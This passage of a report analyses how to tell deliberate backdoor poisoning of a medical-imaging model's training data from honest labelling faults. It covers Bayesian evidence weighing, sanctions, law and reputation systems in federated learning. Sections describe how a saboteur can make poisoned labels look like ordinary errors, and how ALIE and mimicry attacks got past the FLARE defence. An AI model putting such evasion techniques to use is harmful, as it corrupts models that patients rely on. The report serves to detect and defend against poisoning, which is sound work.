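Bayes' rule takes account of the base rate, which a weighted sum leaves out. It starts with a prior, the probability of each explanation before the new evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. The results are then scaled so that they add up to 1:

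P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) · P(E | H_i) / Σ_j P(H_j) · P(E | H_j)

Here H_i is one of the explanations, E is the evidence, and the sum covers all the explanations.

Three groups of explanations are enough for Hospital C, and each has a column in the table below. In the first, C itself poisoned the data. The second covers faulty programs and careless work, where nobody tried to make the model misbehave. It includes a contractor who wrote "clear" without looking, which was dishonest but not an attempt to affect the model. In the third, someone inside or outside the hospital tampered with the data without C's authority.

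Suppose the investigators make three discoveries. The marker is missing from C's archive, only the pneumonia labels are wrong while the other diagnoses on the same images are correct, and the edit log shows that someone changed the labels from the data manager's account. All the numbers are invented:

| | Poisoning by C | Honest fault | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Marker absent from the archive | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
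| Only the pneumonia label wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Edits from the data manager's account | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The likelihoods are how often each explanation would produce the finding. A saboteur would usually have to add a marker, but in 20% of cases he might use one already there, or add it to the archive too. An honest fault would rarely put a new marker on the images, and the 0.02 allows for an export program that did. For the labels, the 0.1 under an honest fault allows for a program that handles pneumonia in a separate field.

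The calculation for the marker and the labels together is:

- Poisoning by C: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036
- Honest fault: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0018
- Third party: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036

The total is 0.0738. Dividing each figure by it gives about 49% for poisoning by C, 49% for a third party and 2% for an honest fault, which was by far the most probable explanation at the start.

The data cannot distinguish C from an intruder, because both would leave the same evidence. The two are still equally likely only because the priors gave each 5%. If the investigators had thought an intruder twice as likely as C at the start, they would still think so now.

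The data manager's account does help to separate them. Multiplying by the last row gives 0.0216, 0.00018 and 0.0036, which normalise to about 85% for poisoning by C, 1% for an honest fault and 14% for a third party.

This result follows from the likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Between poisoning by C and an honest fault, the missing marker has a ratio of 0.8/0.02 = 40, the labels 9 and the account log-in 6. Between poisoning by C and poisoning by a third party, the ratios are 1, 1 and 6, so only the account log-in favours C over an intruder as the explanation.

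The weakest number in the table is therefore the 0.1 for a third party using the data manager's account. It is reasonable for a stranger, who would need a stolen password. But the data manager might have changed the labels himself, against the hospital's wishes, and he would probably use his own account. If half of the third-party cases were of this kind, with a likelihood of 0.6, the average for the group would rise to 0.35, and the result would be about 63% for C and 37% for a third party.

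### Findings that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihoods like this assumes that the findings are independent under each explanation, but they often aren't. Suppose C's export program stamped a marker on every image from one machine and also mishandled the pneumonia field for that machine. The marker and the wrong labels would then have a single innocent cause.

The correct rule for an honest fault H and findings E₁ and E₂ is

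P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H and E₁).

The last term is the chance of finding errors only in the pneumonia labels if the fault was honest and the marker is known to be missing from the archive. If the fault was honest, the missing marker means that something happened during export. A program that altered the images may well have altered one field too, so the chance could be 0.9 rather than 0.1.

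The labels would then be equally likely under all three explanations and would add nothing to the evidence from the marker. Without the account evidence, the probabilities would be about 41% for poisoning by C, 18% for an honest fault and 41% for a third party, so an honest fault would be far from excluded. With the account evidence, they would be 81%, 6% and 13%.

Investigators can find out which calculation is right by running the export program on a few test images. If it adds no marker and leaves the pneumonia field alone, the program is not an innocent cause of both. They would learn more from this than from another statistical test on the same data.

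The signals from training also overlap. A high tracing score, a steady push in C's updates and an early fall in the loss may all be effects of the same 220 wrong labels, even if three investigators report them as separate findings. A faulty import program could produce all three as easily as a saboteur could, so their combined likelihood ratio might be close to 1.

### Where the priors could come from

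The 5% prior for poisoning by C is not based on data. The table below repeats the calculation with lower priors to show how much this matters, using the same prior for C and a third party each time. The last two columns leave out the label finding, as investigators should if it shares an innocent cause with the marker. In every row, the remaining probability is for poisoning by a third party.

| Prior for C and for a third party | Poisoning by C, all findings | Honest fault, all findings | Poisoning by C, labels left out | Honest fault, labels left out |
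|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 85% | 1% | 81% | 6% |
| 1% each | 83% | 4% | 63% | 26% |
| 0.1% each | 61% | 28% | 19% | 78% |

If all three findings are sound and independent, the prior makes only a moderate difference. If two of them overlap, the prior can reverse the conclusion. On the same evidence, C is probably guilty if the prior is 5%, but the fault was probably honest if the prior is 0.1%.

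The best source for a prior would be a record of earlier faults in the same consortium, with the cause of each one. Few consortia will have enough cases. Suppose one has investigated 30 faults and found all of them honest. The true share of deliberate faults could still be as high as 10%, because the chance of seeing 30 honest faults in a row would then be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The record's accuracy also depends on how well people investigated those faults, since an undetected attack would appear as an accident.

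Surveys of AI incidents are weak evidence of how often people poison data deliberately. Public collections rely heavily on news reports, which rarely cover honest defects such as those caused by a broken export program. A survey that asks companies whether anyone has poisoned their data depends on their ability to tell poisoning from an accident, which is the problem this report addresses. Cases such as the ByteDance intern's show that people interfere with AI projects on purpose, but not how often they do so.

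Such surveys also usually measure the share of organisations that suffered an attack, whereas investigators need the share of traced faults that are deliberate. Suppose a survey correctly found that 2% of hospitals had each suffered one poisoning attack in a year. If the average hospital also had one serious honest fault a year, about 2% of serious faults would be deliberate. If it had ten, the share would be about 0.2%. To find that share, a survey would also have to count honest faults, which organisations have little reason to report.

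Wikipedia has counts of both deliberate and honest bad edits, but its figures do not carry over to hospitals. Anyone can edit Wikipedia anonymously within seconds, while a hospital signs a contract and has a reputation to lose, so deliberate damage is presumably much rarer among hospitals. Counts of bad faith can also depend heavily on who does the judging. In the Serbian example, the first count was three times the second.

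Deliberate poisoning probably accounts for a larger share of investigated faults than of all faults. Most honest defects are scattered and do little harm, so nobody investigates them, whereas an attacker aims for a noticeable effect on the model. Nobody has measured how large the difference is.

Investigators must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If they raise the prior because all 220 errors favour "clear", they cannot then present the direction of the errors as further evidence. Similarly, if C's poor reputation from earlier disputes with the consortium has already raised the prior, investigators should not also use it to treat an ambiguous log entry as more suspicious.

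Since people will disagree about the prior, investigators can report the likelihood ratios separately, as many forensic scientists do in court. For Hospital C, they could write that the findings are between 240 and 2,160 times as probable under poisoning by C as under an honest fault. The lower figure leaves out the label finding. They should add that the findings are only six times as probable under poisoning by C as under tampering by a third party. Readers could then apply their own priors and decide how sure they need to be for the action they have in mind.

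The likelihoods are estimates too. Investigators can base some of them on data, for example by taking known export faults at other hospitals and counting how often only one diagnosis was wrong. Nobody has a similar collection of proven sabotage cases, so the figures for deliberate poisoning will remain largely guesswork. A range such as 0.5 to 0.9 shows this uncertainty better than a single number.

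### When an attacker imitates honest mistakes

Even knowing the likelihoods exactly would not always be enough to tell deliberately poisoned data from honest data, because a standard result in statistics limits how well any test can separate the two.

Let P_H be the probability distribution of the data that honest contributors supply, and P_D the distribution of the data that saboteurs supply. Any test accuses a contributor when the data fall into some set A. Its false-accusation rate α is the chance that honest data fall into A, and its miss rate β is the chance that a saboteur's data do not:

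α = P_H(A) and β = 1 − P_D(A)

Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − [P_D(A) − P_H(A)].

The total variation distance between the distributions, TV(P_H, P_D), is the largest gap |P_D(A) − P_H(A)| for any set A. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The gap for a particular test can't exceed the largest possible gap, so

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P_H, P_D).

In the Hospital C example, the pneumonia label is the only wrong one in 90% of deliberate cases and 10% of honest ones, so the distance for this finding is 0.8. A rule that accuses a contributor whenever only the pneumonia label is wrong would accuse 10% of honest contributors and miss 10% of saboteurs. These error rates add up to 0.2, the lowest total possible for a rule based on this finding alone.

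Suppose saboteurs learn of this check and start blanking out the other diagnoses as well, so that only 20% of saboteurs leave errors in the pneumonia label alone. The distance falls to 0.1, and the two error rates of any test based on this finding must add up to at least 0.9. If the consortium accepts wrongly accusing 5% of honest contributors, it will miss at least 85% of the saboteurs.

An attacker who imitates ordinary carelessness well enough cannot be identified from the data. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the limit depends only on the two distributions. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics, warning that an attacker who knows the dataset and its usual errors can produce new errors that closely resemble them, which makes most of the paper's rules ineffective. An employee of Hospital C would know what the hospital's usual errors look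 like.

More data from the same contributor helps only slowly if each delivery looks almost honest. For independent deliveries, the total distance is at most the sum of the separate distances. If each monthly delivery differs from an honest one by 0.02, a year of deliveries differs by at most 0.24, and the two error rates still add up to at least 0.76.

Logs and messages can make a saboteur easier to distinguish from an honest contributor, because the saboteur then has to imitate honest conduct as well as honest data. A saboteur who also produces a convincing code history and never writes to anyone about the plan might still escape detection, but that takes more skill than copying a pattern of errors.

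A saboteur who imitates honest contributors may also do less harm. If the rest of the training is the same, the probability that the model has any particular fault can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the saboteur's distribution of data and the honest one. Suppose honest contributors' data give the model a backdoor 1% of the time. A saboteur whose distribution is within 0.05 of theirs can then succeed at most 6% of the time.

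If the saboteur had kept to Hospital C's usual error rate of 2% among the marked images, he could have changed only about eight labels rather than 220. The marker would then have predicted "clear" much less reliably, and the model might never have learned the backdoor.

This protection disappears if the attacker imitates a rare and serious accident instead of ordinary carelessness. He could choose a ward whose machine already stamps its images, and blank out the same reports that a faulty import program would miss. His data would be identical to the accident's and do just as much damage, so among the faults that reach an investigation, the distance between his data and honest data could be zero.

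A saboteur cannot easily imitate how rarely serious accidents happen. If an honest hospital has a serious fault in its data once in ten years on average, and the faults are independent, the chance of three or more in one year is about 1 in 6,500. A saboteur who poisons data repeatedly will therefore soon stand out. Before relying on that figure, investigators have to check that the three faults did not all come from one unrepaired program.

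## What the judgement changes: sanctions and trust

Doctors are using a model that misses pneumonia, so the consortium has to act before anyone has decided why Hospital C's labels were wrong. Some steps are the same whatever the cause, but others, such as expelling C or reporting it to the police, make sense only if someone there probably acted on purpose.

### Repairs that cannot wait for a verdict

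The consortium should first warn the doctors and have someone re-read recent X-rays with the marker, because the model may have missed patients who still need treatment. It should then withdraw the 400 marked images, which are only 0.2% of the pool, and retrain the model without them. Testing the new model on correctly labelled X-rays with the marker, taken from outside the training data, will show whether it detects pneumonia when the marker is present.

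If the consortium corrected the 220 labels and kept the images, 60% of the marked images would be labelled "pneumonia", and the model could learn the opposite shortcut, predicting pneumonia whenever the marker appears. Covering the marker would prevent this. But that may not be enough if someone poisoned the images on purpose, because they may also have made invisible changes to them. In that case, the consortium would need fresh copies from C's archive.

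C's other 19,600 images need checking too. So do the other hospitals' images, if those hospitals use the same import program.

None of this accuses C of anything, and the consortium can tell its members that the marked images are faulty without saying that C poisoned them. American research institutions have to make a similar distinction when they investigate misconduct. The current regulation from the US Department of Health and Human Services, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), requires them to limit who learns the name of an accused researcher but allows them to acknowledge that the data could be unreliable.

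### How intent predicts what happens next

If a faulty import program wrote "clear" for every blank report, C can correct the program, and the consortium can test it with a few blank reports. The program will not adapt to evade the test. Investigators can also find every affected image by listing those whose reports were blank at the time.

A saboteur who has been caught may choose a less visible mark next time or spread the false labels over several machines. He may also have planted more poisoned images already. Suppose another 40 of C's images are poisoned, and the consortium re-reads a random 500 of the remaining 19,600. The sample would contain about one of the 40 on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. A single poisoned image would hardly stand out among the ten or so wrong labels that C's usual error rate would produce in the sample. If the 40 were clean-label poison, the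 re-reading would find nothing wrong with any of them.

A deliberate poisoner may have designed faults to escape checks, so it is reasonable to distrust their earlier data even after a check has found no fault. The same check is much more reassuring for an honest contributor's data.

However, the risk of receiving more bad data depends on a contributor's practices as well as its intent. A hospital that keeps no logs and never tests its programs may be more likely to send bad data again than a well-run hospital whose only saboteur no longer works there.

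### When to expel a contributor

The consortium can make two mistakes: it can expel an honest contributor or keep a guilty one. Let p be the probability that C deliberately poisoned the data, E the cost of wrongly expelling C and K the cost of wrongly keeping it. The expected cost of expelling C is (1 − p)E, and the expected cost of keeping it is pK. Expulsion is the cheaper choice when pK > (1 − p)E, which means

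p > E / (E + K).

Suppose the consortium rates the harm of expelling an honest contributor and the harm of keeping a poisoner at 9 each. The threshold for expulsion is then 9/18, or 50%. Given the combined findings, the probability that C poisoned the data is 85%, so the consortium should expel C. The expected harm is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 if it expels C and 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 if it keeps C as before.

Under quarantine, C would remain a member, but the consortium would hold back C's new data until independent experts had compared them with the archive. If keeping a guilty C then causes a loss of 1 instead of 9, the threshold rises to 90%. C's probability of guilt is below that, so C now stays under checks, with an expected loss of 0.85.

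The calculation sets the loss from quarantine at zero when C is honest, although the checks take time and may offend C's staff. If that loss is 3, the expected loss from quarantine is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.30, which is barely better than expulsion. If it is 4, the expected loss rises to 1.45 and expulsion is better. Quarantine is therefore the better choice only if it does fairly little harm to an honest hospital.

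The harm from a wrong judgement also depends on what a contributor supplies. The hospital in the mining town may be the only source of silicosis images, so losing it by mistake might do 27 units of harm instead of 9. With K still at 9, the threshold would be 27/36, or 75%.

The rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. On the same evidence, assuming a lower prior and a shared cause for two of the findings lowered C's probability to 19%, well below even the 50% threshold. If reasonable assumptions lead to opposite decisions, quarantine is the better choice while investigators look for more evidence, because a hospital can leave quarantine more easily than recover from a public expulsion.

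The consortium also has to consider the 14% chance that a third party tampered with the data. If an intruder stole a password, C needs better security before it sends more data. Expelling C would not stop an intruder who could get into another hospital's system.

### How American rules grade fault

The research-misconduct regulation applies to biomedical research for which an institution has sought or received US Public Health Service funding, and to related activities such as running a data bank. Institutions must use the revised version for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. To find someone guilty of misconduct, they must show that the person departed significantly from accepted practice, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation is more likely true than not. That last standard corresponds to the 50% threshold, which follows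 when wrongly finding someone guilty and wrongly clearing them are equally harmful.

HHS defines "intentionally" as acting "with the aim of carrying out the act", so the person need not want to cause harm. A contractor who wrote "clear" without opening the X-rays made up data on purpose, so he could be guilty of fabrication even though he had no plan to affect the model. Falsification includes omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, which could cover a hospital that included only its healthy patients. A researcher is reckless if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

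Honest error is not misconduct. The department proposed to define it as "a mistake made in good faith" but dropped the definition after comments that it was unnecessary, according to National Law Review's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*. The institution must prove misconduct and give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error that the accused presents. The accused must prove any separate defence and any circumstances that might reduce the penalty.

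Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the researcher did so intentionally or knowingly after hearing of the allegation. Claiming to have the records but refusing to hand them over is also evidence of misconduct. ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), a guide from an association of clinical research professionals, notes that the new definitions require institutions to document more carefully how they established intent.

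The main American law on computer crime is stricter about purpose. Section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains three offences of damaging a computer:

- Paragraph (a)(5)(A) covers a person who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation.
- Paragraph (a)(5)(B) covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.
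- Paragraph (a)(5)(C) covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, even without being reckless.

C had permission to submit data, so paragraphs (B) and (C) would not normally apply to it. Paragraph (A), however, requires unauthorised damage but not unauthorised access. False labels are information, and the law defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a program, among other things. A contributor who deliberately poisoned a shared model could therefore be guilty under (A). Its lawyers might reply that the consortium's software worked as designed and that the consortium did the training itself, and the wording of the law does not settle that argument.

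The maximum sentence for a first offence under (A) rises from one year to ten if the damage causes certain kinds of harm, including actual or potential impairment of a person's diagnosis or treatment. A model that misses pneumonia could easily cause that harm. But none of the three paragraphs covers a contributor who had permission to submit data and was merely reckless, though an equally reckless intruder would be covered. Victims can also sue under this law, but not over negligently designed software, so the consortium could not use it to sue C over the faulty import program. It would have to rely on its contract with C or on ordinary negligence law.

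Aviation has a scheme to encourage people to report their own mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports since 1976 on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Even when it imposes no penalty, the FAA can still put the new violation on record.

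An act may not count as "inadvertent" even if nobody wanted its result. In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), a federal appeals court considered the case of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. The court said that a pilot who misreads his instruments and flies at the wrong altitude acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to look at them does not. By that reasoning, a data manager who misread a report would qualify for leniency, but one who decided not to open any reports would not.

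| Rule | Deliberate harm | Recklessness | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research misconduct | Misconduct | Misconduct | Not misconduct |
| Computer crime, authorised contributor | Probably an offence | No offence under (a)(5) | No offence under (a)(5) |
| Computer crime, intruder | Offence | Offence | Offence if it causes damage and loss |
| NASA reporting scheme | No protection | No protection | Protection if the pilot reports in time and meets the other conditions |

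### Graded trust during training

Some federated learning systems also have an option between keeping a contributor and expelling it. MUD-HoG, which sorts contributors by the history of their updates, gives unreliable contributors half their normal weight. C supplies 10% of the consortium's data, so half weight would reduce its share of each update to 5%. Gupta and colleagues tested this on blurred images, where it is a sensible compromise. Half weight might not remove C's backdoor, because no other hospital has images with the marker that could counteract what the model learns from C's.

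The method of Bhaskar and colleagues flags contributors whose reported losses are unusual, and reduces their influence without ever excluding them. When it flags a contributor, it sets a counter to a fixed number M, then reduces the counter by one after every round without a new flag. The contributor's updates have a low weight until the counter reaches zero, and then regain their full weight. If the low weight were 0.2, one flagged contributor among five would have 0.2/4.2, or about 5%, of the total influence instead of 20%.

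This method gives malicious and unreliable contributors the same penalty. The test included no honest contributor with faulty data, so it doesn't show how well such a contributor would regain trust.

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each contributor a reputation score between 0 and 1, based on how consistent their updates are over time, how much those updates differ from everyone else's, and how regularly the contributor takes part and responds. Everyone starts at 0.5. A good round adds 0.05 and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15, so it takes three good rounds to make up for one suspicious one.

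A contributor's weight depends on their reputation R and a threshold Θ that changes during training. The contributor has full weight if R is at least Θ, a weight of R/Θ if R is between Θ/2 and Θ, and no weight if R is below Θ/2. If Θ is 0.5, for example, a contributor with a reputation of 0.4 has a weight of 0.8, and the system excludes anyone with a reputation below 0.25.

If reputation depended only on the reward and penalty, an attacker could misbehave in a quarter of all rounds, be caught every time and still keep its reputation, because the rewards for good rounds (0.75 × 0.05) would equal the penalties for bad ones (0.25 × 0.15). The simulated attackers who alternated between good and bad behaviour attacked in 30% of rounds, just above that limit, so an attacker who misbehaved less often would be a harder test.

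The experiments used 100 contributors and 200 rounds. The table gives the final model's accuracy, in per cent, when 20% of contributors were malicious. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Attacking in 30% of rounds | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| ALIE | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |

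Partial weights helped against the simpler attacks. Removing them lowered accuracy under label flipping on CIFAR-10 from 87.5% to 79.8%. The last two attacks imitate honest contributors. In statistical mimicry, the attacker mixes its honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small, constant push. In ALIE, attackers jointly estimate what honest updates look like, then send harmful ones that seem statistically normal. ALIE ruined the model on two of the three datasets. The detection scores reported for ALIE match the model's accuracy under that attack digit for digit, so they are poor evidence of how many attackers the system caught.

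Reputation here also depends little on motive. A saboteur whose updates always push in the same direction can look consistent, while a hospital with a slow internet connection loses points for irregular response times. Younesi and colleagues want contributors to be able to recover their reputation, but in the published algorithm, a contributor whose score falls below Θ/2 loses another 0.15 every round. It can recover only if the server selects it again and scores its new updates. They leave backdoor attacks and better protection for contributors with rare but valid data to future work.

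Such systems can act on weak evidence because mistakenly lowering a contributor's weight for a few rounds does little damage. Expelling a hospital can affect its reputation and its patients for years, so a low score from one of these systems is grounds for investigation but not for expulsion.

### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had to decide how far to distrust an institution after some of its members deceived them. Volunteers and companies around the world submit changes to the kernel, called patches, which the maintainers review.

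In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted several Linux kernel patches under false names to test whether reviewers would notice deliberate flaws. They said they never meant the flaws to end up in the kernel. In April 2021, a student from the same research group sent more patches that seemed useless or wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, believed the experiments were continuing, so he banned contributions from the whole university and proposed removing 190 of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, but said the 190 patches were genuine and the new ones were unrelated to the earlier study.

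The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published a report in May 2021. Kernel developers had re-reviewed 435 contributions from the university, with these results:

| Result of the review | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of repair | 39 |
| Already repaired by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
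| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 80% of the university's patches were correct, so removing them all would have brought back many bugs they had fixed. The review was worth doing because it found 39 faulty patches (9%), but those faults may have been honest mistakes. The Board also reported that reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the 2020 experiment.

The maintainers had good reason to re-examine the university's work, because they knew some of its members had deceived them. Banning everyone at the university was harder to justify as protection. The 2020 patches came from false identities with ordinary e-mail addresses, so a ban on the university's addresses would not have stopped them, and it did stop people who had nothing to do with the experiment. The ban may have worked better as pressure on the university. The university suspended the research,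 and the Board asked it to have experienced developers check its patches before submitting them.

Hospital C's data need the same kind of review. If the consortium concludes that C poisoned the marked images, it should re-examine everything else C contributed without assuming that it is all bad. It should also find out who was responsible, because one department may have deceived the consortium while another supplied sound data.

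### Should intent matter at all?

Leniency for honest mistakes makes people more willing to report them. Suppose a programmer at C is the first to notice the import fault. If every serious fault leads to expulsion, he has a strong reason to correct the program and say nothing about the images already sent. The model would then go on missing pneumonia until someone traced the error.

Leniency toward honest defects also gives attackers an excuse. A saboteur can choose a fault that looks accidental and claim it was a mistake. If investigators can prove intent in only one case in five, the saboteur's expected penalty is a fifth of the official one.

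A deadline can make the excuse less useful. If the consortium is lenient only towards contributors who report a fault before tracing begins, a saboteur can't benefit without giving up his backdoor. The NASA scheme limits abuse similarly, with a ten-day deadline and a five-year rule. A saboteur could still report a harmless fault to appear trustworthy and keep quiet about a harmful one.

The alternative is to make contributors pay for any harm their data cause, whatever the reason. Nobody would have to search a data manager's messages for a motive, and every contributor would have a financial reason to check its data. But the decision would depend entirely on tracing, which can identify the wrong contributor or one whom a rival has framed.

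This kind of liability also costs small contributors the most per image. Suppose a serious fault costs $1 million, and every hospital has a 1% chance of causing one by accident each year. Each hospital's expected bill is then $10,000 a year. That is 50 cents an image for a hospital that sends 20,000 images, and $40 an image for the mining hospital, which sends 250. A small hospital can't count on a smaller bill, because a few hundred bad records can be enough to do serious damage. The mining hospital might reasonably leave, and the model would then get worse at diagnosing miners. Insurance or a limit on each hospital's liability would help, but someone would still have to pay for them.

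A fixed bill might not stop a deliberate attacker either. A company that stood to earn $5 million from the failure of a competing model could treat a $1 million payment as a business expense. Liability without proof of intent is therefore most useful for sharing the cost of repairs, capped at an amount small hospitals can afford. Expelling a contributor still requires a judgement about intent, because the main purpose is to keep out someone who would try again.

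### Recklessness and agreed minimum checks

A rule that punishes recklessness as well as deliberate poisoning falls between these positions. Under such a rule, it is difficult to prove that a contributor knew of the risk. A consortium can make this much easier by listing the known risks in its agreement, along with a few checks that everyone must carry out. If C had signed an agreement with a rule about blank reports, it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about them.

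The checks can be small. Suppose every hospital had to re-read ten random images from each machine before sending a batch. Of C's 400 marked images, 55% had wrong labels, so the chance that ten of them would all be correct is about 3 in 10,000. But ten images drawn from C's whole contribution would have contained no errors 73% of the time, so the agreement has to specify a sample from each machine.

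Other useful rules would be to leave a label empty when the report is blank, record where every label came from, and keep the logs for an agreed period. A contributor that followed all the rules and still sent faulty data would have a good case for honest error. One that knew the rules and skipped the checks would be at least careless. If it also claimed to have done the checks, it lied about a known risk, which is strong evidence of recklessness but not of a wish to damage the model. Quarantine and a share of the repair costs would be a reasonable response, with expulsion if it happened again.

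This standard depends on what someone did, which is easier to establish than their state of mind. It works well for careless contributors but much less well for saboteurs, who can carry out every check and then change the labels. To prevent that, someone outside the hospital should choose the ten images after the hospital has signed its submission. The consortium should also provide the software and pay for the re-reading at its smallest members, so that the cost of the checks doesn't force the mining hospital to leave.
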